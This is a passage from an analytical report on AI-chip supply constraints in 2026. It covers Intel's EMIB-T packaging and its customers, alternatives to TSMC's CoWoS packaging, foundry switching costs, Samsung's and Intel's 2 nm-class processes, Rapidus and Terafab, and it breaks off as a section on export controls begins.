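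The 90 percent yield figure is uncertain. Wccftech's *Intel’s EMIB Hits 90% Yield as Analyst Signals Foundry Breakthrough* attributes it to Jeff Pu, an analyst at GF Securities, and applies it to EMIB in general. The yield could be lower for a package with nine reticles of silicon.

### Moving a design from CoWoS to EMIB-T

A designer who switches to EMIB can keep the transistors and most of the wiring inside a die. The bumps have to change, because EMIB needs dense rows of them above each bridge and usually has a coarser grid elsewhere. One Intel test package mixes bump spacings of 36, 55 and 110 micrometers. Moving the bumps can also require rearranging the power wiring just beneath them.

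The designer then needs a new substrate with a bridge for each fast connection. Synopsys' *Accelerating Next-Generation EMIB-T Packaging* describes packages with more than 30 bridges, which have to carry power as well as signals and are very sensitive to electrical noise. Synopsys sells the software for this work, so it has a reason to emphasize the difficulty. Engineers also have to repeat the tests of heat, warping and memory speed, because results from a CoWoS package don't apply to the new one.

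A CoWoS design is easier to convert to EMIB-T than to the original EMIB. A die designed for CoWoS may have power bumps where a bridge would go. An ordinary bridge would block power to those bumps, but EMIB-T's bridge has vias that can carry power through to them. Gardner claims that customers can move designs without major modifications. Intel's *Semiconductor Chip Packaging* says only that EMIB-T "can ease" the transfer.

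There is some evidence that conversion works. Gardner told EE Times in 2025 that Intel was already producing chips designed for CoWoS and then adapted to EMIB or Foveros, Intel's other main packaging family. Intel hasn't identified the chips or explained how much redesign they needed. They also predate EMIB-T, so they may not have used the newest memory.

Most designers will probably switch when they introduce a new chip. Converting a chip already in production would take engineers' time and might not be finished until the chip was near the end of its sales. A designer who commits to EMIB-T also risks disappointing yields from Intel, and would have to redo the packaging work to return to CoWoS. Preparing both versions would reduce that risk but cost more.

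### Who has ordered Intel's packaging?

Microsoft has made the firmest public commitment to EMIB. On November 18, 2026, Intel and Microsoft announced a long-term agreement under which Microsoft will use EMIB for its own Azure chips (Intel, 2026). Microsoft was the first company to commit publicly to the technology, according to *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* (Shilov, 2026).

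Microsoft and Intel disclosed neither the agreement's value nor the number of chips, according to 金融界's *微软与英特尔达成长期合作，Azure自研芯片将采用EMIB封装* (2026). They also didn't name a chip. Microsoft's first two Maia accelerators used CoWoS-S, and the third, released in October, has compute dies made on TSMC's N2P process. EMIB could be for a later Maia or another Azure processor. The agreement also secures several years of Intel's Xeon server processors, according to Telecompaper's *Microsoft, Intel boost partnership to advance Azure infrastructure*, so packaging may have been one part of a larger deal.

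Google's reported order matters more for AI compute, but neither Google nor Intel had confirmed it. In July, *Intel's EMIB packaging gains traction* (Shilov, 2026) relayed reports that Google had chosen EMIB-T over CoWoS-L for its ninth-generation TPU, codenamed Humufish. Ahmad and colleagues expected the same. In June, *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs* (James, 2026) reported that the booking was for 2028. The accounts agree, but they may come from the same few people in the supply chain.

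In December, Intel said that its first EMIB-T customer had finished a chip design and that production would increase in 2027. It didn't name the customer. The timing fits Google, because Tom's Hardware expects the ninth-generation TPU in 2027.

The evidence for Amazon is weaker. SemiAnalysis wrote in March that Amazon was starting to adopt Intel's EMIB packaging, and Tom's Hardware later mentioned reported talks about packaging chips like Trainium. Intel now reportedly lists Amazon's cloud business among its foundry customers, but a foundry customer may be buying wafers, packaging or both. Amazon has also kept pressing TSMC for more capacity.

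Other possible customers are further off. Nvidia invested $5 billion in Intel in 2025, and the two chief executives mentioned EMIB and Foveros when they announced the investment. DIGITIMES reported that Intel would handle about a quarter of the packaging for Feynman, a later generation of Nvidia chips. Pu expects Meta to use EMIB for a central processor in late 2028. MediaTek was reportedly hiring engineers with EMIB experience in 2025, which would fit its work on Google's TPUs.

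Intel's chief financial officer, Dave Zinsner, said in early 2026 that the company was close to packaging deals worth "billions per year". At Bernstein's cost estimate of $300 per package, $2 billion a year would pay for almost 7 million packages, more than twice Google's reported order. Zinsner must have been counting on several large customers or on much higher prices.

### Intel's first batches and its factories

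According to the December 4 briefing, Intel has begun making the 120 mm EMIB-T package, which has about 20 bridges, compared with 12 in an 80 mm package. Intel has also validated HBM for packages of this class from three suppliers, which 권 takes to be Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron.

Having three suppliers helps a designer who can't get enough memory from one of them. But the validation covers only a class of package, and GeekRadar says a particular memory stack still has to pass electrical and thermal tests in the customer's own product. A designer also can't easily replace one maker's HBM with another's after finishing the layout.

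Intel didn't disclose its assembly yield. Lee said substrate yield was above the year-end target but didn't say what the target was. Even a good substrate yield wouldn't show how many packages survive assembly.

Gardner said Intel had supplied customers with more than 20 test chips in 2026, which suggests that more companies are interested than have placed orders. Intel has shipped more than 150 million products with its earlier packaging methods, but many were presumably PC processors, which are much smaller than an accelerator and have no HBM.

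Intel packages chips in Rio Rancho, New Mexico, where it opened a large plant in 2024, and in Penang, Malaysia. Construction of the advanced packaging plant in Penang is 99 percent complete. A separate assembly and test plant there, PG18, began initial operations in 2026 and will officially open in January 2027. Intel plans to spend about $2.7 billion on equipment and automation in Penang over two years starting in 2027.

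That is about $1.35 billion a year. TSMC's 2026 budget for advanced packaging, testing, mask making and other items is roughly five to ten times as much, at $6 billion to $13 billion. Intel may get more packages per dollar, since EMIB needs no wafer-level assembly, and the $1.35 billion excludes its New Mexico spending. But Intel doesn't publish its monthly packaging capacity, so outsiders can't tell how many accelerators the new equipment will support.

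The New Mexico plant could also package dies from TSMC's Arizona fabs if the designer has chosen EMIB, so they wouldn't have to go to Taiwan. The Blackwell dies now made in Arizona use CoWoS-L, so the plant can't package them.

### What TSMC gives to contractors

Different companies can perform different stages of CoWoS. TSMC has long outsourced some of the last stage, mounting the modules on substrates, to ASE, SPIL and Amkor.

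This frees space and workers at TSMC but doesn't directly increase the number of interposer wafers it can process. A contractor would also have to mount the dies and memory on the interposer to increase that number. ASE and SPIL now offer complete processes similar to CoWoS, and TSMC's preference for accelerators has pushed server processors toward them. According to Wang, TSMC's contractors were expanding in July 2026.

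Subtracting analysts' estimates of TSMC's capacity from UBS's figures for the whole industry leaves about 30,000 wafers a month at other companies at the end of 2026 and 50,000 at the end of 2027. Both results could easily be wrong by half, because they are small differences between large estimates from different sources.

AMD's server processors will use much of this capacity. Morgan Stanley expects them to need 270,000 wafers from contractors in 2027, and the estimates above imply that contractors will have a total capacity of about 480,000. That leaves about 210,000 wafers for everyone else, enough for about 2 million packages of 5.5 reticles. Some of those wafers will go to networking chips and other products.

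When Amkor broke ground on its Arizona packaging campus in October 2025, it expected production to start in early 2028. Since then, TSMC has signed its ten-year agreement with Amkor, and Nvidia has committed $1.5 billion to Amkor's US expansion. The money may speed up later phases, but the first building is unlikely to contribute much before 2028.

Tom's Hardware reports that Intel has also outsourced some EMIB production to Amkor's plant in Songdo, South Korea, and that the companies plan to extend this to Arizona and Portugal. A forecast that adds up the capacity of Intel, TSMC's partners and Amkor may therefore count the same plants twice.

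### Powertech, AMD and Samsung

Powertech, Taiwan's second-largest packaging contractor, has developed a panel method called PiFO. It puts wiring layers above and below the chips and connects the layers with copper pillars. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Capacity Crunch Reportedly Pushes U.S. AI Chipmakers to Powertech* relays a Taiwanese press report that several American AI chip companies had placed large orders and that most of the capacity for 2026 was already booked. Powertech planned to invest a record NT$40 billion (about $1.3 billion) that year, double its 2025 investment.

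Industry sources in the same report put PiFO's cost about 30 percent below that of CoWoS-L. They gave no yield or package size, so the saving may not hold for the largest accelerators. Even TSMC, which has far more packaging experience, doesn't expect panels to replace CoWoS soon for its most demanding products. Powertech seems more likely to start with smaller AI chips.

AMD's own bridge method, the Elevated Fanout Bridge, places the bridge on top of a standard substrate, so the substrate maker doesn't have to embed it. A contractor such as ASE or Powertech can assemble the package with existing types of equipment. AMD used the method for its MI250X accelerator in 2021 and is now expanding it as a second option beside CoWoS, according to Borecraft's *AMD scales bridge packaging to route around TSMC’s CoWoS bottleneck*, a summary of trade-press reports. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, wants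 to keep both methods and use whichever suits demand.

AMD's packaging method avoids the CoWoS lines, but every package still needs a substrate. Unimicron, Nan Ya PCB and Kinsus have reportedly sold out of high-end substrates, with orders reaching into 2028 and 2029. AMD needs its Taiwanese suppliers to expand, and has promised to invest more than $10 billion in them over three years.

Samsung offers I-Cube, which places dies side by side, and X-Cube, which stacks them. It can also supply the logic dies and the HBM. Ahmad and colleagues report that Samsung presented an eight-layer silicon interposer for HBM4E at a 2026 conference. Samsung estimated that this was 20 percent fewer layers than the memory would otherwise need. A simpler interposer would be cheaper, but it is still a large piece of silicon with the same size and yield limits as CoWoS-S.

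Samsung barely appears in reports of customers looking for alternatives to CoWoS. Its packaging service makes most sense for a designer who also buys Samsung's logic dies. A company using TSMC's dies would have to send them to a rival foundry, and Intel and the contractors already want to package those dies.

### How much could this add by 2027 and 2028?

C.C. Wei welcomed Intel's packaging in July 2026 because it would help TSMC sell more wafers. It can do that only while TSMC has dies that it can't package itself. Every accelerator that Intel packages with TSMC's dies still needs HBM and N3 or N2 wafers.

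By the earlier estimates for 2026, unlimited packaging would have raised Rubin output by at most 25 percent before the dies ran out, and not at all if only 55 percent of the dies worked. The 25 percent increase would have required about 25,000 more packaging wafers a month.

In 2027, TSMC should process about 2 million CoWoS wafers if its capacity grows steadily from 130,000 to 200,000 a month. The 210,000 wafers left at the contractors would add 11 percent. Intel will probably contribute little, because it is only starting to raise production. Even half a million EMIB-T packages would replace only 50,000 CoWoS wafers at 5.5 reticles each, or 100,000 at nine.

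Intel could matter much more in 2028 if it packages three million TPUs. Those would otherwise need 300,000 to 600,000 CoWoS wafers, depending on package size, or 11 to 22 percent of what TSMC might process that year. The contractors would add another 12 percent if they kept their capacity from the end of 2027 and AMD's server processors needed no more of it. Alternative suppliers could then handle about a quarter to a third as much accelerator packaging as TSMC. The TPU order is unconfirmed and Intel hasn't disclosed its yield, so a smaller contribution is quite possible.

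Dies for the extra packaging capacity are also more likely to be available in 2028, when most of TSMC's new N3 fabs should be in production. Memory supply could still limit production, since 3 million TPUs with 12 HBM stacks each would need 36 million stacks, or 30 percent of estimated world demand in 2026.

Substrates are a more immediate problem, since CoWoS, EMIB and AMD's bridge all need large ones. Intel's 120 by 120 mm substrate uses somewhat less material than the 120 by 150 mm one TSMC once planned for a similar amount of silicon, but EMIB substrates are harder to make because they have bridges embedded in them. If substrate makers can't expand quickly enough, an order placed with Intel may take substrates away from a CoWoS customer.

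Even then, a second supplier would change who gets accelerators. If Google moves packaging of its ninth-generation TPU to Intel, it will need less CoWoS capacity, and TSMC can offer the freed capacity to Amazon, AMD or smaller designers who have no EMIB version of their chips. Those companies will be able to use it only if they have secured enough wafers and memory stacks.

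## Can other foundries make the logic dies?

A designer who changes foundries, unlike one who changes only packaging suppliers, has to replace the transistors, along with most of the wiring, all of the masks and many of the ready-made circuits. Samsung and Intel both want the logic-die business, and the shortage of N3 wafers gives designers more reason to consider them.

### What engineers have to redo

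Engineers first describe a chip in code that specifies what its circuits do in each clock cycle. A designer can take this code to Samsung or Intel almost unchanged, but nearly every later step depends on the foundry's manufacturing process.

Software turns the code into standard cells, small prebuilt circuits such as logic gates. Each foundry has its own cell library, with different sizes, speeds and power needs. The software then places and connects the cells under the foundry's design rules, such as the minimum wire width and the minimum gap between two contacts. A layout that follows TSMC's rules would break many of Samsung's, so engineers have to place and wire the cells again and check that every signal still arrives on time.

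The circuits that communicate with HBM or with neighboring dies can be harder to move to another foundry. They are partly analog, so they depend on exact voltages and currents, and small differences between two foundries' transistors can stop them from working. If nobody sells a tested HBM4 interface for the new process, the designer has to commission one or develop it in-house.

A foundry supplies its design rules and transistor models in a process design kit, which it releases in numbered versions as the process matures. Customers use version 0.5 mainly to explore the process. By version 0.9, the rules are stable enough for serious product design.

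Moving a design from N3 to Samsung's SF2, Intel's 18A or TSMC's own N2 also changes the type of transistor. In N3, the gate that switches the current covers three sides of an upright silicon fin, while in the other three processes it surrounds thin horizontal sheets. 18A also puts the power wiring on the back of the wafer, which leaves more room for signal wiring on the front but changes how engineers deliver power and remove heat.

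A designer who moves from N3 to N2 also has to adapt to new transistors, so changing foundries adds the least work when the designer was going to start a new chip anyway.

A redesigned chip still needs test chips, new masks and qualification. As an illustration, if the redesign takes nine months, the first wafers take four, testing takes three and a corrected version takes another four, the designer has a working chip after 20 months. A designer that starts switching foundries during a shortage may therefore get no chips until supply conditions have changed.

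### What a move costs

Foundries and designers rarely publish the cost of moving a chip design to another foundry. International Business Strategies, a consulting firm, has estimated that designing a new 2 nm chip costs about $725 million, including software and prototypes. Moving an existing design should cost less, because the designer can reuse the architecture and most of the software.

Suppose designing a second version of a chip for another foundry costs $300 million. Spread over three million chips, that is $100 each, which is little for an accelerator that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Spread over 100,000 chips, it is $3,000 each. Google or Nvidia could easily pay for a second version, but a startup might struggle to.

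A delay caused by changing foundries can cost much more than the engineering. A company that sells a million accelerators a year for $30,000 each takes in $2.5 billion a month, so a one-month delay would postpone sales worth eight times the cost of the move. This supports Thompson's argument about the risk of switching.

But the calculation changes if the designer keeps its TSMC version and moves to another foundry only the chips that TSMC lacks the capacity to make. A second version that adds 100,000 accelerators earns $3 billion in sales, and a delay to it doesn't hold up the first. Chiam and colleagues similarly argue that TSMC's technical lead matters less to customers who can't get enough wafers.

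### Dual sourcing, dividing the work and bargaining

Dual sourcing means having two foundries make the same product. Apple did this in 2015 with the A9 phone processor, which both TSMC and Samsung made. The two versions had different die sizes but had to behave alike, because buyers didn't know which one they would get.

Tesla plans to do the same with AI5, its next self-driving chip. Elon Musk said in 2025 that TSMC's and Samsung's versions would differ slightly because each company turns the design into a physical layout differently, but that Tesla's software should work identically on both. Tesla has to pay for two layouts and two sets of masks and test both chips, but a problem at one foundry won't stop production entirely. Tesla still can't move wafer orders between them at short notice, because it has to reserve capacity at each one in advance.

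A designer can avoid some of this duplication by giving different chips to different foundries. AMD has done this within a single package since 2019, when it bought the compute dies of its server processors from TSMC and the input/output die from GlobalFoundries. Input/output circuits benefit less from a newer node, so they are good candidates for a second supplier.

Having another foundry make only the processors and network chips could save many N3 wafers without moving the compute dies, which are the most difficult. Suppose that each GPU uses 16 cm² of N3 silicon for its compute dies and 4 cm² for its share of processors and network chips. If another foundry made the processors and network chips, the same number of N3 wafers would support 25 percent more GPUs. But the designer would then need both foundries to deliver, and a delay at either one would leave the other's dies in storage.

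A designer can also use a second foundry as a bargaining tool, by making test chips there and letting TSMC know. TSMC doesn't charge as much as it could, so the designer would probably ask for more capacity rather than a lower price. Granting that request changes who gets TSMC's wafers but not how many there are, unless the threat of losing orders persuades TSMC to build more fabs. To make the threat believable, the designer has to spend money on real engineering.

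News that a company is "working with" Samsung or Intel is therefore hard to interpret. The company might be planning to make millions of chips there or trying to strengthen its bargaining position with TSMC, and the early engineering would look much the same.

### Samsung's 2 nm process and its Texas fab

Samsung began making chips with gate-all-around nanosheet transistors in 2022, more than three years before TSMC, but its early 3 nm process had poor yields and attracted few large customers. Its 2 nm process, SF2, uses the same type of transistor, and Samsung makes phone processors with it in South Korea.

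Samsung doesn't publish yields for its SF2 process. Press estimates from late 2025 were around 50 to 60 percent, mainly for phone chips, and are too old to show current yields. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined* links the company's big Tesla contract to its yield problems. A foundry with weak yields has unused capacity and a reason to offer good terms, so the contract is better evidence that Samsung needed a customer than that its yields were competitive.

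Samsung will make Tesla's chips at a new fab in Taylor, Texas. *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip* (Nam, July 2026) reported that Samsung had finished its version of AI5. A Samsung engineer wrote on LinkedIn that the design had reached tape-out and that the Taylor fab would make it on the 2 nm process, but deleted the post after news outlets reported it.

Reports conflict on the progress of Samsung's fab in Taylor, Texas. In September, Farooqui's *Push to make Tesla chips sees Samsung's Texas fab begin production early* (2026) reported that production had begun ahead of schedule. Two months later, Free Press Journal's *Samsung's Texas Chip Plant To Begin Trial Operations In December* (2026) said trial operations would start in December and mass production in 2027. Both could be right if Samsung ran some early wafers on the first machines before the whole line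 was ready. Either way, the fab won't supply chips in volume before 2027.

Samsung's contract with Tesla is worth $16.5 billion and runs until the end of 2033. That averages about $2 billion a year, or roughly 15 percent of Samsung's current foundry revenue. At an assumed price of $20,000 per wafer, that would buy about 98,000 wafers a year, or 8,000 a month. Tesla will probably buy fewer wafers in the first years and more later.

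A contract of that size matters a lot to Samsung but much less to the supply of AI compute, because AI5 goes mainly into Tesla's cars and robots, not data centers. Musk has said that AI6, the next chip, could also be used to train models. Chiam and colleagues report that TSMC shares the work on both AI5 and AI6, so even Samsung's best-known AI customer still uses TSMC.

Samsung's work for Nvidia bears more directly on the shortage. Chiam and colleagues wrote in March that Samsung Foundry had entered Nvidia's data center supply chain, but the public part of their article doesn't name the product. It may be a chip that uses technology Nvidia licensed in late 2025 from Groq, a startup that had chosen Samsung's 4 nm process two years earlier. Groq's design stores data in memory on the logic die, so it needs neither HBM nor CoWoS. Such a chip would avoid all of the scarcest inputs. But each die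 holds little data, so running a large model takes a great many dies, and they suit running models much better than training them.

An order from Broadcom, which helps design Google's TPUs, would be a larger opportunity for Samsung. *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error* (Liang, 2026) describes Broadcom's 2 nm orders as only potential, and argues that yields and output at Taylor will decide whether Samsung can turn large orders into a broader recovery. Tesla's chips will be the first public test of production at Taylor.

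### What a 70 percent yield at Intel means

Intel's most advanced process in volume production is 18A, which the company compares with TSMC's 2 nm class. According to Intel's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026), output in the second quarter of 2026 was about 25 percent above target and more than 50 percent above the first quarter's. The cost of Intel's main Panther Lake laptop processor had fallen by about half since the start of the year.

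In November, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said 18A's yield had reached 70 percent. Rojas (2026) points out in *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* that Tan didn't say which measure of yield he meant. The omission matters for AI chips because a yield figure means little without the die size.

If 70 percent of 1 cm² dies have no defects, the simple model used earlier gives a yield of 0.7⁸, or about 6 percent, for an 8 cm² die. A wafer with room for 65 dies the size of Rubin's would supply four defect-free dies. If the 70 percent refers to a 4 cm² die, the 8 cm² die yields 49 percent and the wafer supplies 32, slightly more than the 29 from the illustrative TSMC process with 0.1 defects per square centimeter.

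The less favorable reading seems more likely. Panther Lake accounts for much of 18A production, and its compute die is only a little over 1 cm². Intel's first server processor on 18A, Xeon 6+, also divides its cores among many small dies. Spare circuits would save some of the defective large dies, and Intel's yield is still improving. But Intel has not yet shown that it can make large dies on 18A in volume at a competitive cost.

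A designer could adapt by using smaller dies. With 1 cm² dies at a 70 percent yield, most of the silicon would be usable, and Intel's packaging could join the dies together. The designer would need more connections between dies, which take up area and use power, and would have to plan the whole chip around them. This is another reason to expect Intel to manufacture a new design before a copy of an existing GPU.

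### The first outside customer for 18A-P

On November 18, 2026, Tan announced that Intel had signed its first external customer for 18A. *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer* (Stan, 2026) reports that the customer chose 18A-P, an improved version that had entered risk production in June. Designs for 18A also work on 18A-P, so circuit blocks that suppliers have already tested on 18A remain useful.

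Intel plans to use 18A-P in its own products by the end of 2026, and 권 (2026) expects full operation from 2027 (*인텔 "1.8나노급 18A-P 공정, 외부 고객사 확보*). Production for the outside customer could take longer. 박 (2026) reports in *인텔, 18A-P 첫 외부 고객 확보…파운드리 재건 신호탄?* that Intel hasn't disclosed the date or volume of that production, and that the agreement is separate from Microsoft's packaging deal, announced the same day.

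It isn't entirely clear why this customer counts as the first. Stan notes that Intel hasn't explained how it differs from Socionext, a Japanese chip designer that said in August it would develop chips on 18A-P. Microsoft announced in February 2024 that it would have a chip made on 18A, and Amazon's cloud business made a similar announcement that September. If Intel still considered the November customer its first, the earlier announcements probably hadn't led to firm production orders.

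That history shows that a signed customer may have committed to very little. A company can pay for access to a design kit, make a few test chips or agree to develop a product, and still decide against mass production. Even after completing a tape-out, it has to pay only for masks and the first wafers. Its commitment is strong once it has reserved a minimum number of wafers, with a penalty for not taking them, but foundries usually keep such terms secret.

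The announcement also doesn't show that the customer will make AI accelerators. Stan mentions unconfirmed reports linking Apple with 18A-P for future Mac processors. Those chips have much smaller dies than an AI GPU, so they would better suit Intel's current experience.

### Intel's 14A process

Intel designed 14A, the successor to 18A, with outside customers in mind from the start. In July 2025, it warned investors that it might stop developing the process if no major outside customer committed to it. A year later, Tan said Intel had fully committed to high-volume production in 2028, after risk production for its own products in the second half of 2027. He mentioned progress with outside customers and more demand for Intel's own chips. 14A no longer seems to depend on finding an outside customer first.

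Intel says that 14A's defect density and transistor performance are better than 18A's were at the same stage. That is encouraging, but 18A had a difficult start, so the comparison doesn't show how 14A will measure up to TSMC's processes. TSMC plans to begin volume production of A14 in the same year.

Intel released version 0.9 of its 14A design kit in October 2026 (Blackwood, 2026, *Intel’s Q3’26 financial results*). Earlier in the year, it had predicted that customers would start making early design commitments in the second half of 2026 and make more in the first half of 2027 (*1Q2026 Earnings Call*, 2026). By the end of October, Intel hadn't named an outside customer for high-volume 14A production.

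A customer that started serious design work with the October kit would probably tape out in late 2027 or 2028. After fabrication, testing and qualification, its chips could arrive in volume in late 2028 or 2029. Intel's 2028 date is therefore an optimistic guide to when 14A could relieve a shortage of AI dies.

Intel also plans to use high-NA EUV machines for 14A, while TSMC is waiting until 2030. C.C. Wei said in October that the wait didn't put TSMC at a disadvantage, according to 张's transcript. The machines can't print a Rubin-sized die in one exposure, so Intel's early start may help its own laptop and server chips, which have small dies, more than its customers' AI chips.

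### Who is paying for Intel's foundry

Intel's foundry business is still losing money, with an operating loss of $2.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026. The loss was $1.9 billion in the third quarter, according to *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* (Hsiao, 2026). Nearly all of the business's revenue comes from other parts of Intel. In the second quarter, outside customers paid it $293 million, which was 5 percent of its $5.8 billion in revenue and less than 1 percent of TSMC's revenue.

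In August 2025, the US government agreed to buy about 10 percent of Intel for $8.9 billion. Most of the money came from CHIPS Act grants that the government had awarded but not yet paid, and the rest came from a program for secure military chips. The purchase therefore gave Intel less than $8.9 billion in new money, but it removed some conditions and some doubt about whether Intel would be paid. The government also received the right to buy another 5 percent cheaply if Intel ever owns less than 51 percent of its foundry business, which discourages Intel from selling that business.

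SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, invested $2 billion in Intel the same month. Nvidia invested $5 billion in September as part of an agreement to jointly develop Intel processors for data centers and PCs. Neither promised to buy wafers. A month later, The Next Platform's *fixing intel foundry is like stopping tripping down the stairs* (2025) remarked that Intel couldn't wait forever for Nvidia to decide about its processes.

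The three investments total $15.9 billion, about two years of Intel's foundry losses at the 2026 rate. The comparison is rough because the losses include depreciation on machines Intel has already bought. New factories need much more money. Intel expects to spend over $20 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, about a third of TSMC's budget, and significantly more in 2027.

Intel raised much of the additional money by selling shares to ordinary investors in August 2026. Blackwood puts the sale at $23 billion and Martin (2026), in *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand*, at $20 billion. The banks running such sales can often buy 15 percent more shares than originally planned, which would explain the $3 billion difference. The sale brought in more than the government, Nvidia and SoftBank had invested together, so Intel's survival as a manufacturer now depends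 less on political support than it did in 2025.

The government can still influence customers. Chiam and colleagues think companies will win favor with the administration by sending work to Intel. The Defense Department has also paid for outside companies to develop chips on Intel's 18A process through the RAMP-C program, which Intel completed in 2026. This gives designers experience with 18A, but a political incentive is unlikely to persuade a designer to accept a large accelerator that arrives late or costs much more.

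### Will Intel have wafers to sell?

Intel can't make enough of its own server processors. Martin reports that Tan blamed low yields and long production times on the older Intel 3 process, a shortage of substrates for EMIB packages, and an explosion in October that killed two workers and shut a factory in Israel. New 18A customers wouldn't directly compete for Intel 3 wafers. But Intel has to divide engineers, cleanroom space and substrates between the two processes, and its data center business had an operating margin of 40 percent in the second quarter.

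Weak PC demand could free some of Intel's 18A capacity for outside customers just as 18A-P begins full operation. Intel makes most of its 18A wafers for laptop processors, and it expects PC revenue to fall by 20 percent in the fourth quarter of 2026, with weak demand until at least mid-2027. Intel will want part of the freed capacity for new server processors, which also use 18A.

If demand for Intel's own chips recovered, Intel, unlike TSMC, would have to choose between outside customers' wafers and its own more profitable processors. A contract can guarantee some capacity, but customers will probably want to see Intel honor one during a shortage before they rely on Intel for a major product.

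### Rapidus and Terafab

Rapidus is a Japanese company founded in 2022 to make 2 nm chips with technology from IBM. The Japanese government provides most of its money, and Toyota, Sony and other large companies have also invested. Rapidus started a pilot line in Hokkaido in 2025 and plans volume production in the second half of fiscal 2027 (October 2027 to March 2028). It reportedly plans to make about 25,000 wafers a month after an initial ramp, compared with roughly 90,000 for TSMC's N3.

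Rapidus wants to attract designers who need fewer chips and want them quickly. It processes wafers one at a time rather than in batches, which shortens the wait for each result. Tenstorrent and Preferred Networks, two smaller AI chip designers, have announced plans to use it. Rapidus could help startups that can't get enough capacity from TSMC, but it has never made a chip in volume. It has to learn to manufacture at the leading edge without the years of practice on older nodes that TSMC, Samsung and Intel had.

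Terafab is much more ambitious and less certain. Musk told Tesla shareholders in November 2025 that such a factory might start at 100,000 wafers a month and eventually reach one million. Epoch AI's estimate of world output at the 3 to 5 nm nodes in 2025 works out to about 280,000 wafers a month.

At the earlier figures of 20 EUV exposures per wafer and 75 exposures an hour, a fab processing 100,000 wafers a month needs about 37 lithography machines, more than 40 percent of what ASML plans to make in 2027. One million wafers a month would take about 365 machines, or more than four years of production at the 2027 rate. Spending more wouldn't by itself shorten that time, because ASML's other customers need the machines too.

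Terafab also needs a working manufacturing process and people who can run it. TSMC could supply both if its talks about using the site succeed, since Wei insists that TSMC operate any plant involved (张's transcript). Such an agreement would add a TSMC-run factory that someone else pays for. It could relieve the shortage, but it wouldn't give chip designers an alternative to TSMC.

The table compares the projects as of early December 2026. The dates come from the companies' plans or press reports of them, and refer to the first volume production rather than a full factory.

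| Project | Process | Earliest volume production | Capacity | Named AI customers | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, Taylor | SF2 (2 nm) | 2027 | Not published | Tesla | Yield and the speed of the ramp |
| Intel 18A-P | 18A-P | 2027 | Not published | None | Yield of large dies, and wafers left after Intel's own needs |
| Intel 14A | 14A | 2028 | Not published | None | Whether outside customers commit to volume |
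| Rapidus | 2 nm | Late 2027 to early 2028 | About 25,000 wafers a month planned | Tenstorrent, Preferred Networks | First attempt at volume production |
| Terafab | Undecided | No reliable date | 100,000 wafers a month at first, by Musk's early target | Musk's own companies | Process, operator and EUV machines |

### Will the shortage create a second source?

On TSMC's July 2026 call, an analyst asked Wei about Samsung's memory profits, the government's support for Intel and the American companies talking to both. Wei said money and government help were welcome, but foundries win business through technology, manufacturing and customers' trust. He said choosing a foundry was "not buying milk from 7-Eleven", because a customer who dislikes one can't just walk to the next store (TSMC's transcript).

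Tesla's experience suggests that if the other foundry already has a process and a building, a move can take less than the roughly five years Wei estimates. Musk said in October 2025 that Samsung would make AI5 alongside TSMC, and Samsung's version reached tape-out about nine months later. If volume production begins in 2027, the move will have taken roughly two years from that announcement. However, Samsung already made Tesla's previous self-driving chip, so the companies knew each other well, and some of the work probably began before the announcement.

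TSMC's technical lead is narrower than its market share suggests. Intel already mass-produces chips with power wiring on the back of the wafer. TSMC will introduce its version with A16 and will not bring it to the A14 family until A12 in 2029. But a new feature helps customers only if it comes with good yields and tested circuit blocks, and TSMC still leads on both.

Manufacturing is a bigger weakness for the challengers. The Next Platform reports that Intel struggled with its 10 nm process and canceled 20A in 2024 to focus on 18A, and argues that Intel must now deliver each step without faltering. The rapid growth of 18A output in 2026 is good evidence that Intel has improved. Samsung has not yet provided comparable evidence from Taylor.

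Trust takes the longest to earn because a designer can learn whether a foundry is reliable only by depending on it. The shortage helps Samsung and Intel by letting them prove themselves with chips that customers couldn't otherwise get, but few large AI designers have publicly taken that chance. Wei said in October that more customers were taking part in the development of TSMC's A14 than in N2's at the same stage, according to 张. This shows that those customers are staying with TSMC, but they could also be testing Intel's 14A.

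Rival foundries may help AI more by making other chips than by making AI dies. With Panther Lake, for example, Intel moved the compute die of its PC processors from TSMC back to its own fabs, although TSMC still makes the graphics die for some versions. If Apple moved some Mac processors to Intel's 18A-P process, that would free more of TSMC's wafers for the large AI dies that are hardest to make elsewhere.

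If Samsung and Intel each set aside 10,000 wafers a month for data center AI chips in 2028, they would together supply 240,000 a year. By the estimates given earlier, AI products would use roughly 1.06 million N3 wafers in 2027 if total N3 output rose by 12 percent. The new supply would equal about 23 percent of that, or 11 percent if the two companies got half as many good dies per wafer as TSMC. Neither company has announced orders on that scale.

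How much of this output would add to the world's supply depends on where the machines come from. Wafers from 18A lines that Intel has already equipped would add to it. A new fab that takes EUV machines TSMC would otherwise have bought adds nothing while those machines are scarce. It may even reduce the number of AI chips for a few years if the new operator gets fewer good dies from each wafer.

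## How do export controls and China's own capacity change the picture?

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to keep AI chips from China by policing thousands of resellers and data centers and by regulating the few factories that make and package the chips. These rules affect the supply of accelerators elsewhere, because the chips that Nvidia is allowed to sell to China use wafers, packaging and memory that other customers want. The rules also give China more reason to build its own supply.

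### How concentration gives governments leverage

TSMC's dominance in packaging would interest any antitrust agency, but American agencies have little power over a company in Taiwan. Akimitsu argues that this is why governments use export controls and industrial policy instead. He draws on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who describe how a state that controls the center of a network can cut others off (the chokepoint effect) and watch what passes through (the panopticon effect).

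The American rules apply to chips made in Taiwan through the foreign direct product rule. This rule covers foreign-made goods if they, or the major equipment in the plant that made them, are the direct product of certain American technology or software. Every leading-edge fab uses American machines and design software, so the rule covers TSMC's and Samsung's advanced chips. The United States used a version of it in 2020 to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company that also designs AI accelerators.

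China has similar leverage over minerals. On Akimitsu's concentration index, rare earth processing scores 8,100, the same as advanced packaging, and gallium production scores close to 9,800. China has required licenses for gallium exports since 2023.

### How TSMC came to make dies for Huawei

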